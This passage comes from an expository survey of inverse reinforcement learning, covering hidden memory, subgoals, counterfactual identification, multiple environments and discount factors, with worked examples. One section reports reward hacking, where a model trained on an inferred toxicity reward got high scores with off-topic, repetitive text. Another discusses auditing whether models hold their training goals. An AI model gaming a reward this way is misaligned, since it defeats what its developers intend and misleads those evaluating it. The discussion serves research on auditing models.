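These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. A doctor may be able to correct one poor treatment, but not if it kills the patient, and practising on patients may be unacceptable. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) instead train a model to infer the expert's hidden information.

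A learner can also use knowledge about the task. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. One such rule is that a car must reach its destination and return home without leaving the road. The learner looks for a reward and a policy that match the expert's feature counts and satisfy the rule with at least a given probability. In the paper's examples, the rule improved the learned policy, most of all when there were few demonstrations.

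Djeumou and colleagues also point out that a learner with less information than the expert may have to behave differently even if it knows the true reward. A driver in fog, for example, should go more slowly than one with a clear view. Different behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the learner has inferred the wrong reward.

### One bit of memory

A car that drives to a destination and back must take different actions at the same junction, depending on whether it has reached the destination yet. The information missing from the state is a fact about the car's past. Similarly, a courier who delivers parcels alternately to a left and a right door must remember which door came last. If the state records only that the courier is at the gate with a parcel, the data will show the courier going left from that state on half the trips and right on the other half.

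A reward that depends only on the current state and action can explain these proportions, for example by making both doors equally good, but it cannot explain the alternation. Under the standard models, it gives the courier the same chance of going left on every trip, so ten alternating deliveries have a probability of at most $1/1{,}024$. If the courier uses one bit of memory to keep track of which door comes next, the probability is $1/2$, because only the first door is uncertain. The ten deliveries therefore favour the explanation with memory by a factor of 512. The blood-pressure data had no such pattern because each patient was a separate case.

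Djeumou and colleagues model memory with a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states, a rule for choosing an action from the current memory state and observation, and a rule for updating the memory. The learner can pair each task state with each memory state to make a larger task in which the expert needs no further memory.

The courier's larger task has two states at the gate, "left next" and "right next". A reward of 1 for going to the door that comes next now explains the alternation. But the courier may alternate out of habit and have no preference between the doors, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners. The bit that determines which door comes next may also be outside the courier's head, for instance if the depot hands out parcels for the two doors in turn and the learner cannot see the labels. All three explanations fit the same trips. Someone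 could test the last one by giving the courier two parcels in a row for the left door.

At best, the learner can infer the memory states up to relabelling, because swapping the names of the two states throughout the model changes nothing observable. A courier who counts deliveries in fours, using four memory states, could behave the same way as one with two. The learner can therefore find the smallest memory that explains the behaviour, but can't tell whether the courier's memory is larger. It also learns nothing about memories that never affect an action, such as who gave the best tip.

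Memory also makes the reward more ambiguous. The earlier task with 10 states and 3 actions left 10 numbers undetermined when the expert was noisy. One bit of memory doubles the states to 20, so there are 60 rewards, but the policy provides only 40 numbers and 20 remain undetermined. This count assumes that the learner knows what the expert remembers at every step.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay study a related problem in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (2025). A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. It moves between them when certain events happen, and the reward depends on the current internal state. The learner is given the events that occur in each state of the task, but has to infer the machine from the probabilities of the expert's actions after each possible sequence of events, up to some length.

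If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, the machine must be in different internal states after those histories. The courier goes right after a delivery to the left door and left after a delivery to the right door, so the machine needs at least two states. Matching actions don't show that the internal states are the same, because the expert may act differently later. Shehab and colleagues turn such constraints into a logic problem and use a solver to find a machine that satisfies them. They prove that sequences of a certain finite length are enough to recover the true machine, up to differences that the policy does not reveal. That length depends on the size of the task and an upper limit on the number of internal states.

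The learner therefore has to know roughly how much the expert could remember and which events matter. If a courier changes doors only after every hundredth delivery, a record of 50 deliveries may contain no change. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, note that omitted memory and habitual plans can invalidate standard models of route choice, because these models assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the traveller's next decision.

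### Subgoals and abandoned plans

People often divide a long task into parts. Someone on the way to a museum might first head for the station, which they know well, and work out the rest from there. A learner that assumes they planned the whole route at once may infer the wrong destination.

Suppose the museum is to the left and a stadium is to the right, beyond the station. The learner starts by treating the two destinations as equally likely and assumes that a traveller takes the step that suits their plan 90 per cent of the time. It sees the traveller go right to the station and then turn back towards the museum. A second learner makes the same assumptions but allows a 50 per cent chance that someone going to the museum will go to the station first.

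| | Probability of the museum after the step right | Probability of the museum after the turn back |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 10% | 50% |
| Possible subgoal at the station | 36% | 83% |

The first learner treats the two steps as conflicting evidence that cancels out. The second can explain both as parts of one plan.

Cundy and Filan's *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The expert can choose ready-made sequences of actions as well as single steps, and the learner considers the different ways the expert could have combined these into its path. Cundy and Filan tested the method on Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Including hierarchical structure greatly improved predictions of which article a player was trying to reach. The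 method still outperformed the standard one with only a weak prior about the players' subplans.

A subgoal can look like a reward. A traveller may pass through a station because it is a convenient landmark or because they enjoy being there. Trips that start at the station can help distinguish the two, since someone who uses it only as a landmark has no reason to stay. The learner also needs some limit on which places can be subgoals, because otherwise it can explain every detour as a plan with another stop.

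An expert may also start a plan and give it up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), model people who plan only part of the way, act, then plan again. The learner keeps a set of possible goals and partial plans. After each action, it gives more weight to those that predicted the action and extends the plans where necessary. In experiments, this method inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including from behaviour with failure and backtracking.

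Suppose the courier walks to a locked gate, turns round and fetches a key. A learner that assumes perfect planning has trouble explaining the first walk, because a perfect planner would have fetched the key first. A learner that allows for short-sighted planning can infer that the courier wanted to get through the gate all along.

The learner cannot observe the part of a plan that the expert never carried out. If a courier walks to a locked gate, every plan that begins with that walk predicts it equally well, so only the learner's assumptions about planning favour one continuation over another. If the courier then goes home, they may have given up on a delivery they still want to make, or they may no longer want to make it. Unlocking the gate the next day and watching whether the courier goes through would help show which, since only a courier who still wanted to make the delivery would have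 a reason to do so.

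## Predicting the expert's behaviour without knowing the reward

A depot manager can predict where tomorrow's parcels will go without knowing what the couriers want. If couriers who reach a locked gate go home three times in four, the manager can plan around that rate, whether they have given up or mean to come back.

### Counting

The simplest way to predict the expert's behaviour is to count how often it takes each action in each state, which is a basic form of behavioural cloning. If the expert was in some state 400 times and took one action on 276 of those occasions, the learner estimates that action's probability at 69 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The learner does not need to know the expert's planner, beliefs, discount factor or construal, because the counts already reflect their effects.

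This works only if the learner records everything the expert responds to. Otherwise, as with the missing blood pressure readings, the counts average over situations that the expert treats differently. The expert must also have visited each state often enough. Competent experts avoid bad situations, so a record of careful driving contains few examples of how the driver handles a skid.

The counts also cover only the conditions under which the expert made its choices. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so sales records contain almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that instead inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher petrol tax, could make most citizens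 better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

### A reward for a weather vane

A learner can always turn its counts of observed actions into a reward. Suppose a weather vane points west on 30 per cent of days, and the learner treats each direction as an action. It sets the reward for each direction to the log of that direction's frequency, so west gets $\log 0.3$, or about −1.2. A maximum-entropy expert with this reward and $\alpha = 1$ points in each direction exactly as often as the vane does.

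The reward fits perfectly, but it contains only the information already in the counts. It does not explain why the vane points west, and the same method would have worked for any other pattern of winds. A good fit of this kind is therefore no evidence that the expert wants anything.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) reach a similar conclusion without an entropy bonus. They show that the behaviour of any system that takes in signals and produces outputs is optimal for some combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, though this interpretation may be trivial. Only a deterministic system has an interpretation that makes its behaviour uniquely optimal.

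Rewards of this kind can still improve a language model's writing, even though they don't explain why the model writes as it does. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers often train them to continue a text as an expert did. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, this training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and the trained model's log-probabilities provide a reward for each token. Because a log-probability is never positive, the method measures the reward relative to an earlier version of the model before using it for further training.

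### One environment is not enough

The log-probability reward ranks policies correctly as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Choosing a different reward that fits the policy would not make it safe to change either one. Skalse and Abate prove this in four theorems about a learner that has the right behavioural model and knows the expert's exact policy.

The first two concern new dynamics. If the behavioural model is unaffected by redistributing reward over next states, as all three standard models are, the policy does not determine which policies would be optimal under any other dynamics, even dynamics that differ in only one state. Whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that fit the policy have a STARC distance under the new dynamics that equals the maximum of 1 or is arbitrarily close to it.

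The other two theorems give the same result for a new discount factor, with any behavioural model that potential shaping does not affect. The only exception is a task in which actions do not affect what happens next, because the discount factor then does not change the best choice.

Earlier, errors of this kind came from a wrong assumption about the expert's beliefs or patience. Here every assumption is correct, and the errors come from using the reward in a new environment. A good prior might still lead the learner to a reward that works there, but behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee it.

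Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes redistribution, but it does not solve the problem. The impostor reward that led the agent to keep trying the jammed door had this form. The payoffs in economists' models of dynamic choice also have it, and economists have found that predictions under new dynamics generally still depend on which of the fitting payoffs the researcher picks.

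### Predictions that do not depend on the choice of reward

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual, and say that it is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions under which a counterfactual is identified, assuming that the researcher knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private payoffs.

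| Change to the task | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Removing an action | Yes |
| Adding a fixed, known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Adding an action whose reward is a weighted average of existing ones | Yes |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group of people another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Changing the dynamics | Generally not |

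The two-state task shows why a fixed penalty differs from a percentage penalty. Under the true reward, the expert gets 0.1 for each step it stays in A and 1 for each step in B. Under the impostor reward, it gets 9 for going through the door and nothing in B. Suppose we add a penalty for being in B.

| Charge in B | Value of going, true reward | Value of going, impostor | Value of staying for ever, either reward |
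|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 a step | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 95 per cent of the reward | 0.45 | 9 | 1 |

A fixed charge lowers both rewards by the same amount, so they still differ only by potential shaping, and both predict that an optimal expert will stay. The percentage charge lowers the true reward by 0.95 a step but leaves the impostor unchanged, so the impostor wrongly predicts that the expert will still go.

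Removing an action can also change the expert's choices at earlier steps. The traveller, for example, could reach the museum by tram, or by taking a bus to a square and then one of two lanes. The learner assumes a maximum-entropy expert with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It has seen the traveller take the bus 62.8 per cent of the time and use the two lanes equally often, but it does not know what the museum is worth. The council then closes one of the lanes.

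With the log of the policy as the reward, taking the tram gives $\log 0.372 = -0.99$, taking the bus gives $\log 0.628 = -0.47$, and walking down the remaining lane gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The bus is now worth

$$-0.47 + 0.9 \times (-0.69) = -1.09,$$

which is 0.1 less than the tram. The learner predicts that the traveller will take the bus 47.5 per cent of the time. This is correct, because under the true reward the tram is worth 1 and the bus 0.9. A cloned policy would still take the bus 63 per cent of the time.

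Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this method works for any restriction on the available actions, such as removing a treatment from a menu. The method also gives the correct change in value compared with the expert's current policy.

The learner can make this prediction without knowing the true reward, but it still needs the right model of the expert's planner. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with $\beta = 1$ could have produced the same record by valuing the bus route 0.52 more than the tram. That traveller values one lane as much as two, so closing a lane would leave the figure at 63 per cent.

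Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a real example from American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because there was little guidance about their true values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added evidence from land resale prices, and a statistical test rejected the zeros. The old and new versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted opposite effects from a measure that raised the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

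A researcher who can predict behaviour may still be unable to tell whether people will be better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that identifying the new behaviour is necessary but not always sufficient for identifying the change in welfare.

### An expert with an unknown world model

In those examples, the expert's beliefs match the true dynamics. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops that assumption outside the environment where the learner has watched the expert. The expert is an AI system, and the learner can observe its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls utility and writes as $Y$. The AI's causal world model stays hidden. This model is a set of rules that generate each variable from other variables and unobserved factors, so it also implies what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

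Bellot and colleagues call an AI grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for all the observed variables after each possible decision:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

Here $V$ stands for the observed variables, $P_d$ for their true probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ for their probabilities in the AI's model. An AI might become grounded through long training by trial and error, although two world models can make the same predictions about everything that happens in training and different ones about what would happen after a change.

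An AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if the learner can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the learner can rule out every decision but one.

Their Theorem 1 covers an intervention that fixes some variables $Z$ at the value $z$. For each decision $d$, let $k_d$ be the probability in training that the context was $c$ and $Z$ happened to equal $z$, let $u_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $q_d$ be the probability that $Z$ had some other value. A grounded AI is weakly predictable in context $c$ if and only if this inequality holds for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$:

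$$\frac{u_d\,k_d}{k_d+q_d} \;>\; \frac{u_{d^*}\,k_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest average utility that $d$ could have after the intervention, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ could have. These averages are uncertain because $Z$ had a different value in some training cases, and nobody saw how those cases would have turned out at $z$. The left side assumes the worst about them and the right side assumes the best. If the left side is still greater, the AI will not choose $d^*$.

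### Two treatments

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the learner can see a patient's type. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and an outcome of 1 is good.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
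| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now everyone also takes a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so their outcomes stay the same. Both do well with treatment 1, but only type 4 does well with treatment 0. The other 60 per cent of patients could have any outcome. Treatment 1 may therefore work for 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent.

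In the worst case for treatment 1, its success rate minus that of treatment 0 is

$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4,$$

and in the worst case for treatment 0, the difference the other way is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. To rule out a treatment, the learner would need one of these lower bounds to be above zero. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both match the training data exactly. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. The learner knows what the AI is trying to achieve and how each treatment worked in training, but it cannot tell which one the AI will now choose.

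The outcome depends heavily on how unusual the new situation is. Suppose a share $p$ of patients had blood pressure at level 1 in training, with the same success rates among them of 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 50 per cent for treatment 0. The first lower bound is then

$$p - (0.5p + 1 - p) = 1.5p - 1,$$

which is above zero when $p$ is more than two thirds. The learner could then rule out treatment 0, and since only one treatment would be left, the AI would be strongly predictable.

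The bounds are tighter if the AI is also grounded in environments where experimenters have fixed some of the same variables. They are also tighter if the learner knows something about the causes, for example that a recorded variable accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and the outcome. Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds.

| What the learner assumes or knows | Lower bound for treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Lower bound for treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
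|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy, which is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The new patients are older, and 90 per cent of them have blood pressure at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

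The bound of −1 in the last row is the same bound the learner would have with no data. If the AI knows only that something will change, its past behaviour does not rule anything out.

### Fairness and harm

People may also want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define both fairness and harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Under their definition, an AI believes a decision is fair if, according to its world model, the person would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another sex or race.

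The learner cannot infer this belief from behaviour. Suppose a decision works for 70 per cent of one group. In the AI's model, changing those people's group might make the decision work for none of them or for all of them, so the difference in success rate could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero, so the learner can never conclude that the AI regards its decision as unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, which is too wide for the learner to conclude that the AI regards the decision as nearly fair.

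A treatment harms a patient if they would have done better with the default treatment. In training, treatment 1 worked for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. If treatment 0 is the default, treatment 1 could harm anywhere from zero per cent of patients, if it works for everyone the default would have helped, to 40 per cent, if it fails all of them. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because nobody receives both treatments at the same moment.

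### Inferring a language model's training reward

When the expert is an AI system, researchers can at least compare the inferred reward with the one they used in training, whereas they can't check a reward inferred from a person's behaviour against the true one. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Insights from the Inverse*, using two small Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

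They first trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated the trained model as the expert and paired its non-toxic outputs with toxic outputs from the original model. The learner looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic output in each pair higher. The reward was a weighted sum of features that the original model computed from the text. They tested the inferred reward on 500 sentences, half of them toxic, and used it to train new models.

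| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the inferred reward | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Toxicity probability before training | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| After training on the known reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| After training on the inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the known one. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the known reward barely changed its behaviour. When the first round of training had gone badly, the smaller model's inferred reward was only 50 per cent accurate, and using it increased toxicity to 16.51 per cent.

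The accuracy figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the training reward. Both inferred rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward, so neither can be an exact copy of that reward. The learner also compared toxic text with non-toxic text, so it might have learned to recognise toxicity without learning much about the expert.

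Joselowitz and colleagues also found that the reward was ambiguous in practice. Fitting the smaller model's reward for 60 rounds produced 60 versions. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. However, it also makes it harder to tell what the model is optimising for.

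### Keeping many rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian inference to estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. They divided the data into five rounds, using each round's result as the prior for the next, and the distribution narrowed from round to round. They also tried a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. Under the inferred reward, the expert's answer scored higher than the original model's 72.5 per cent of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9 per cent with the 8-billion one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

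Bou and colleagues then used the inferred toxicity rewards to train new models. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers want. The model avoided toxic words, but its text was off-topic and repetitive, and it ended abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original classifier. A reward can therefore classify existing texts fairly well and still fail when a model is trained to maximise it.

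A narrowing distribution shows that the data favour some rewards over others within the family the learner considers. Here that family contains only weighted sums of fixed features, and the true reward may lie outside it. The distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer, as it did for the learner that assigned high probability to the pedestrian having noticed the bike lane.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on the pairs of texts that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method worked better than earlier ones on several measures when tested on models trained to avoid toxic language, and the resulting reward was more useful for retraining.

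### Training reward and internal goals

These experiments show that a model's outputs can contain enough information to build a reward that resembles the training reward and can replace it, but they do not show that the model itself pursues that reward.

Suppose that training against the toxicity classifier has only taught a model to avoid a list of swear words. The list and the classifier agree on most test sentences. If learners are scored by agreement with the classifier, one that correctly inferred the list would lose marks wherever the two differ, while one that wrongly inferred the classifier would get full marks. Agreement with the training reward is a good test of what the model is pursuing only if training instilled the intended goal, and whether it did is often what researchers want to find out.

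The model may contain neither kind of goal. Training can change how often a model produces each text without giving it anything that represents a reward, and a reward can still fit such behaviour perfectly, as it does for the weather vane. Researchers could test whether the classifier or the list better predicts behaviour by using prompts that invite polite insults. A model that avoids only swear words would write such insults freely, while one that avoids whatever the classifier marks as toxic would not, provided that includes polite insults.

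## Evidence and assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Prompts that invite polite insults help distinguish the two explanations of the model's behaviour because the explanations predict different answers. Similarly, if several rewards fit an expert's policy equally well, the learner can watch the expert in an environment where those rewards would lead to different choices.

### Watching the expert at a jammed door

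A learner that had adopted the wrong reward failed when the door jammed, but watching the expert with the door jammed can help a learner tell the wrong reward from the true one. Both rewards give 0.1 for staying in A, but the true reward gives nothing for going and the wrong one gives 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, both make a maximum-entropy expert go 57 per cent of the time while the door works.

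If the expert knows that the door has jammed, it also knows that both actions will leave it in A. The future is the same either way, so it cancels:

$$Q_\alpha(A,\text{stay}) - Q_\alpha(A,\text{go}) = r(A,\text{stay}) - r(A,\text{go}).$$

This difference is 0.1 under the true reward and −8.9 under the impostor. The expert would stay 52.5 per cent of the time under the true reward, but about once in 7,300 visits under the impostor. Seeing the expert stay once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by nearly 4,000.

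The learner can now go back to the working door, where going is better than staying by 0.30. The immediate reward for going is 0.1 lower, so the future must contribute 0.40, which after discounting means that B is worth 0.45 more than A. The log of the probability of going is −0.55, so

$$r(B) - r(A,\text{go}) = V_\alpha(B) - V_\alpha(A) - \log \pi(\text{go} \mid A) = 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.$$

The learner has inferred all three rewards, apart from a constant that it could add to each of them.

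### The general condition

In any task, the expert's policy leaves one function of the state undetermined. With two environments there are two such functions, $h$ and $k$. A wrong reward can fit both policies only if the same change to the reward counts as potential shaping in both environments:

$$\gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s) = \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,k(s') - k(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

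The door gives three equations: $h(A) = k(A)$ from staying, $h(B) = k(A)$ from going, and $h(B) = k(B)$ from B. All four numbers are therefore equal, so the only shaping left adds the same amount to every reward.

Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a learner can infer the reward up to a constant if it can choose the environments in which it watches an optimal expert. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two environments are enough for a maximum-entropy expert if the equations above force $h$ or $k$ to be constant. They did not say how to check this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation:

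$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

Each $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The full matrix has a column for each of the $2|S|$ unknown values of $h$ and $k$, and its rank is the number of independent constraints on them. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank condition holds. That constant corresponds to the one missing constraint.

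The condition is often easy to meet. It held in all 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-square grid when the environments differed only in how often the expert's moves did not go as intended. But when a learner estimates the dynamics from data, small errors can raise the rank and make the test pass when it should fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin that grows with the estimation error.

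These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, new dynamics cannot eliminate shaping, but this kind of shaping is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. The learner can still use new dynamics to infer how an average reward divides among outcomes. For the cautious pedestrian, stepping into a bike lane with a 20 per cent chance of collision has an average reward of −10. If the learner finds that the average is −25 in a street where the chance is 50 per cent, it can solve two equations to find that a safe step is worth 0 and a collision −50.

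### What other environments do not reveal

Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the learner tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. An expert might love sunshine, but it gets the same amount whatever it does, so its choices do not reveal that preference.

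Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits the observed experts also gives the best policy in a particular new environment. In a grid with wind, the reward was never identifiable, and after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow the possible rewards. The inferred reward still gave the best policy under new wind patterns, because the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can control the wind.

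They found the same in a model of a company that chooses how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the learner could still predict investment when productivity became much more volatile. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, it could infer the weights exactly.

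A second environment does not help much if the planner is unknown. A planner that minimises a reversed reward fits the behaviour at the jammed door as well as it did at the working one. New environments can rule out a fixed habit of going 57 per cent of the time, since the expert goes only 47.5 per cent of the time when the door is jammed. But a planner that can be any function of the environment could just be a list of habits, one for each environment.

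The expert must also know that the environment has changed. Suppose the expert has not noticed that the door is jammed and still tries to go 57 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the expert has noticed will conclude that pushing the door is worth 0.30 more than staying. When the learner combines this with the behaviour at the working door, it infers a reward equal to the log of the policy, up to a constant. This reward only describes what the expert does, but the second environment has made the learner confident in it.

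### One known reward in each state

If the learner cannot find a second environment, it can fix the shaping function by assuming the reward of one anchor action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this to any known average of the rewards in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The researcher chooses the weights $\mu$ and supplies the value $g$. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor, which may be a different action in each state. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner estimates the expert's policy and solves a set of linear equations,

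$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a'),$$

and then calculates the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

Suppose the learner knows that, at the working door, staying is worth 0.1 and each step in B is worth 1. The equations then correctly give a reward of 0 for going. But a researcher who thinks of B as a place where nothing happens might set its reward to 0, and the equations would then give 9 for going, which is the impostor reward. This reward fits the expert's behaviour at the working door perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from that behaviour, but it could be detected from the expert's behaviour at a jammed door.

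Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read stories in instalments. The researchers assumed that quitting a story has a reward of zero and that no further rewards follow, which let them separate the pleasure of reading an episode from the hope that the next one will be good. All other rewards are therefore relative to whatever the reader would do instead. If readers have something better to do at weekends, some of that difference will appear as lower enjoyment of the story.

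Other data can take the place of an anchor. If a hospital has records of patients' average outcomes in each state under the expert's policy, the learner can use these averages as $g$, even if the records omit the treatments. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding such data improved the inferred rewards compared with anchor methods that used only behaviour.

This method always gives a unique reward if every action has nonzero probability, even when the expert is not a maximum-entropy planner. In that case, the reward may not be the expert's own. An anchor therefore addresses the ambiguity within a behavioural model but provides no evidence that the model is right.

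### Experts who differ in patience

Two experts with the same reward can also act as two environments if they have different discount factors. Patient and impatient experts react differently to the impostor reward, which moves a delayed payoff to the present. When the experts share the same dynamics and the learner knows both discount factors, Rolland and colleagues' rank condition becomes simpler. Take any function $f$ of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action:

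$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,b)\, f(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a, b.$$

The learner can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when every such $f$ is constant, so the actions must lead to places that are different enough. The working door meets this condition because staying leads to A and going leads to B, which forces $f(A) = f(B)$.

However, learners rarely know how patient people are. Rawat and Rust write that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. They cite *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which proves less. According to its abstract, unknown discount factors enlarge the set of rewards that fit the experts' behavior.

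Yao and colleagues prove that, for any set of discount factors the learner might assume, one rank test determines whether some reward can explain all the experts, and another determines whether that reward is unique up to a constant. If the assumed factors are wrong, there may be no such reward, which would alert the learner to the error. But exactly one reward, up to a constant, may still explain all the experts, and it may be wrong.

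The evidence that experts' behaviour can reveal their discount factors comes from three small simulated tasks with three experts each. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had any reward that fit the behaviour. With two experts in the simplest task, every combination had exactly one reward that fit, and about 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. The researchers leave to future work the question of when the reward is identifiable in general.

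More experts can help when each one supplies more numbers than it adds unknowns. In a task with 10 states and 3 actions, each new expert supplies 20 independent action probabilities and adds one unknown, its discount factor. At the working door, though, each new expert supplies only the probability of going and still adds one unknown. The learner can offset a small change in the reward by slightly changing each expert's discount factor, so no number of experts would be enough to determine the reward.

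Even an approximate answer can be informative. One of the paper's algorithms estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in the simplest task. These were not the true values, but they put the three experts in the right order of patience. This assumes that the experts want the same thing. If one doctor takes patients off ventilators sooner than another, the first may give less weight to later outcomes or may worry more about harm from ventilators.

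### Tasks where the goal is obvious

A learner can also start from tasks in which it already knows what the expert wants. Anderson and colleagues took this approach in their 2025 study of professional tennis servers. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the state is the score within a game and the action is the direction of the serve. The researchers assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and estimated how the servers believed each direction affected their chances.

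Knowing the reward would not have been enough, because too many sets of beliefs could explain the same serves, so the researchers also restricted the form that the beliefs could take. Their assumption about the goal is reasonable but could be wrong. For example, a server might sometimes serve in a less promising direction to stay unpredictable in later games. Under a model that counts only the present game, this choice would look like the result of a false belief about the serve.

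Reddy and colleagues used known goals in the same way to estimate what Lunar Lander players believed about the physics, but then used those beliefs to help the players with new landings. This works only if the beliefs carry over to the new situation, which they may not always do. For example, a tennis player may know exactly how well a serve works but misjudge the risks of an investment.

### Learning the planner

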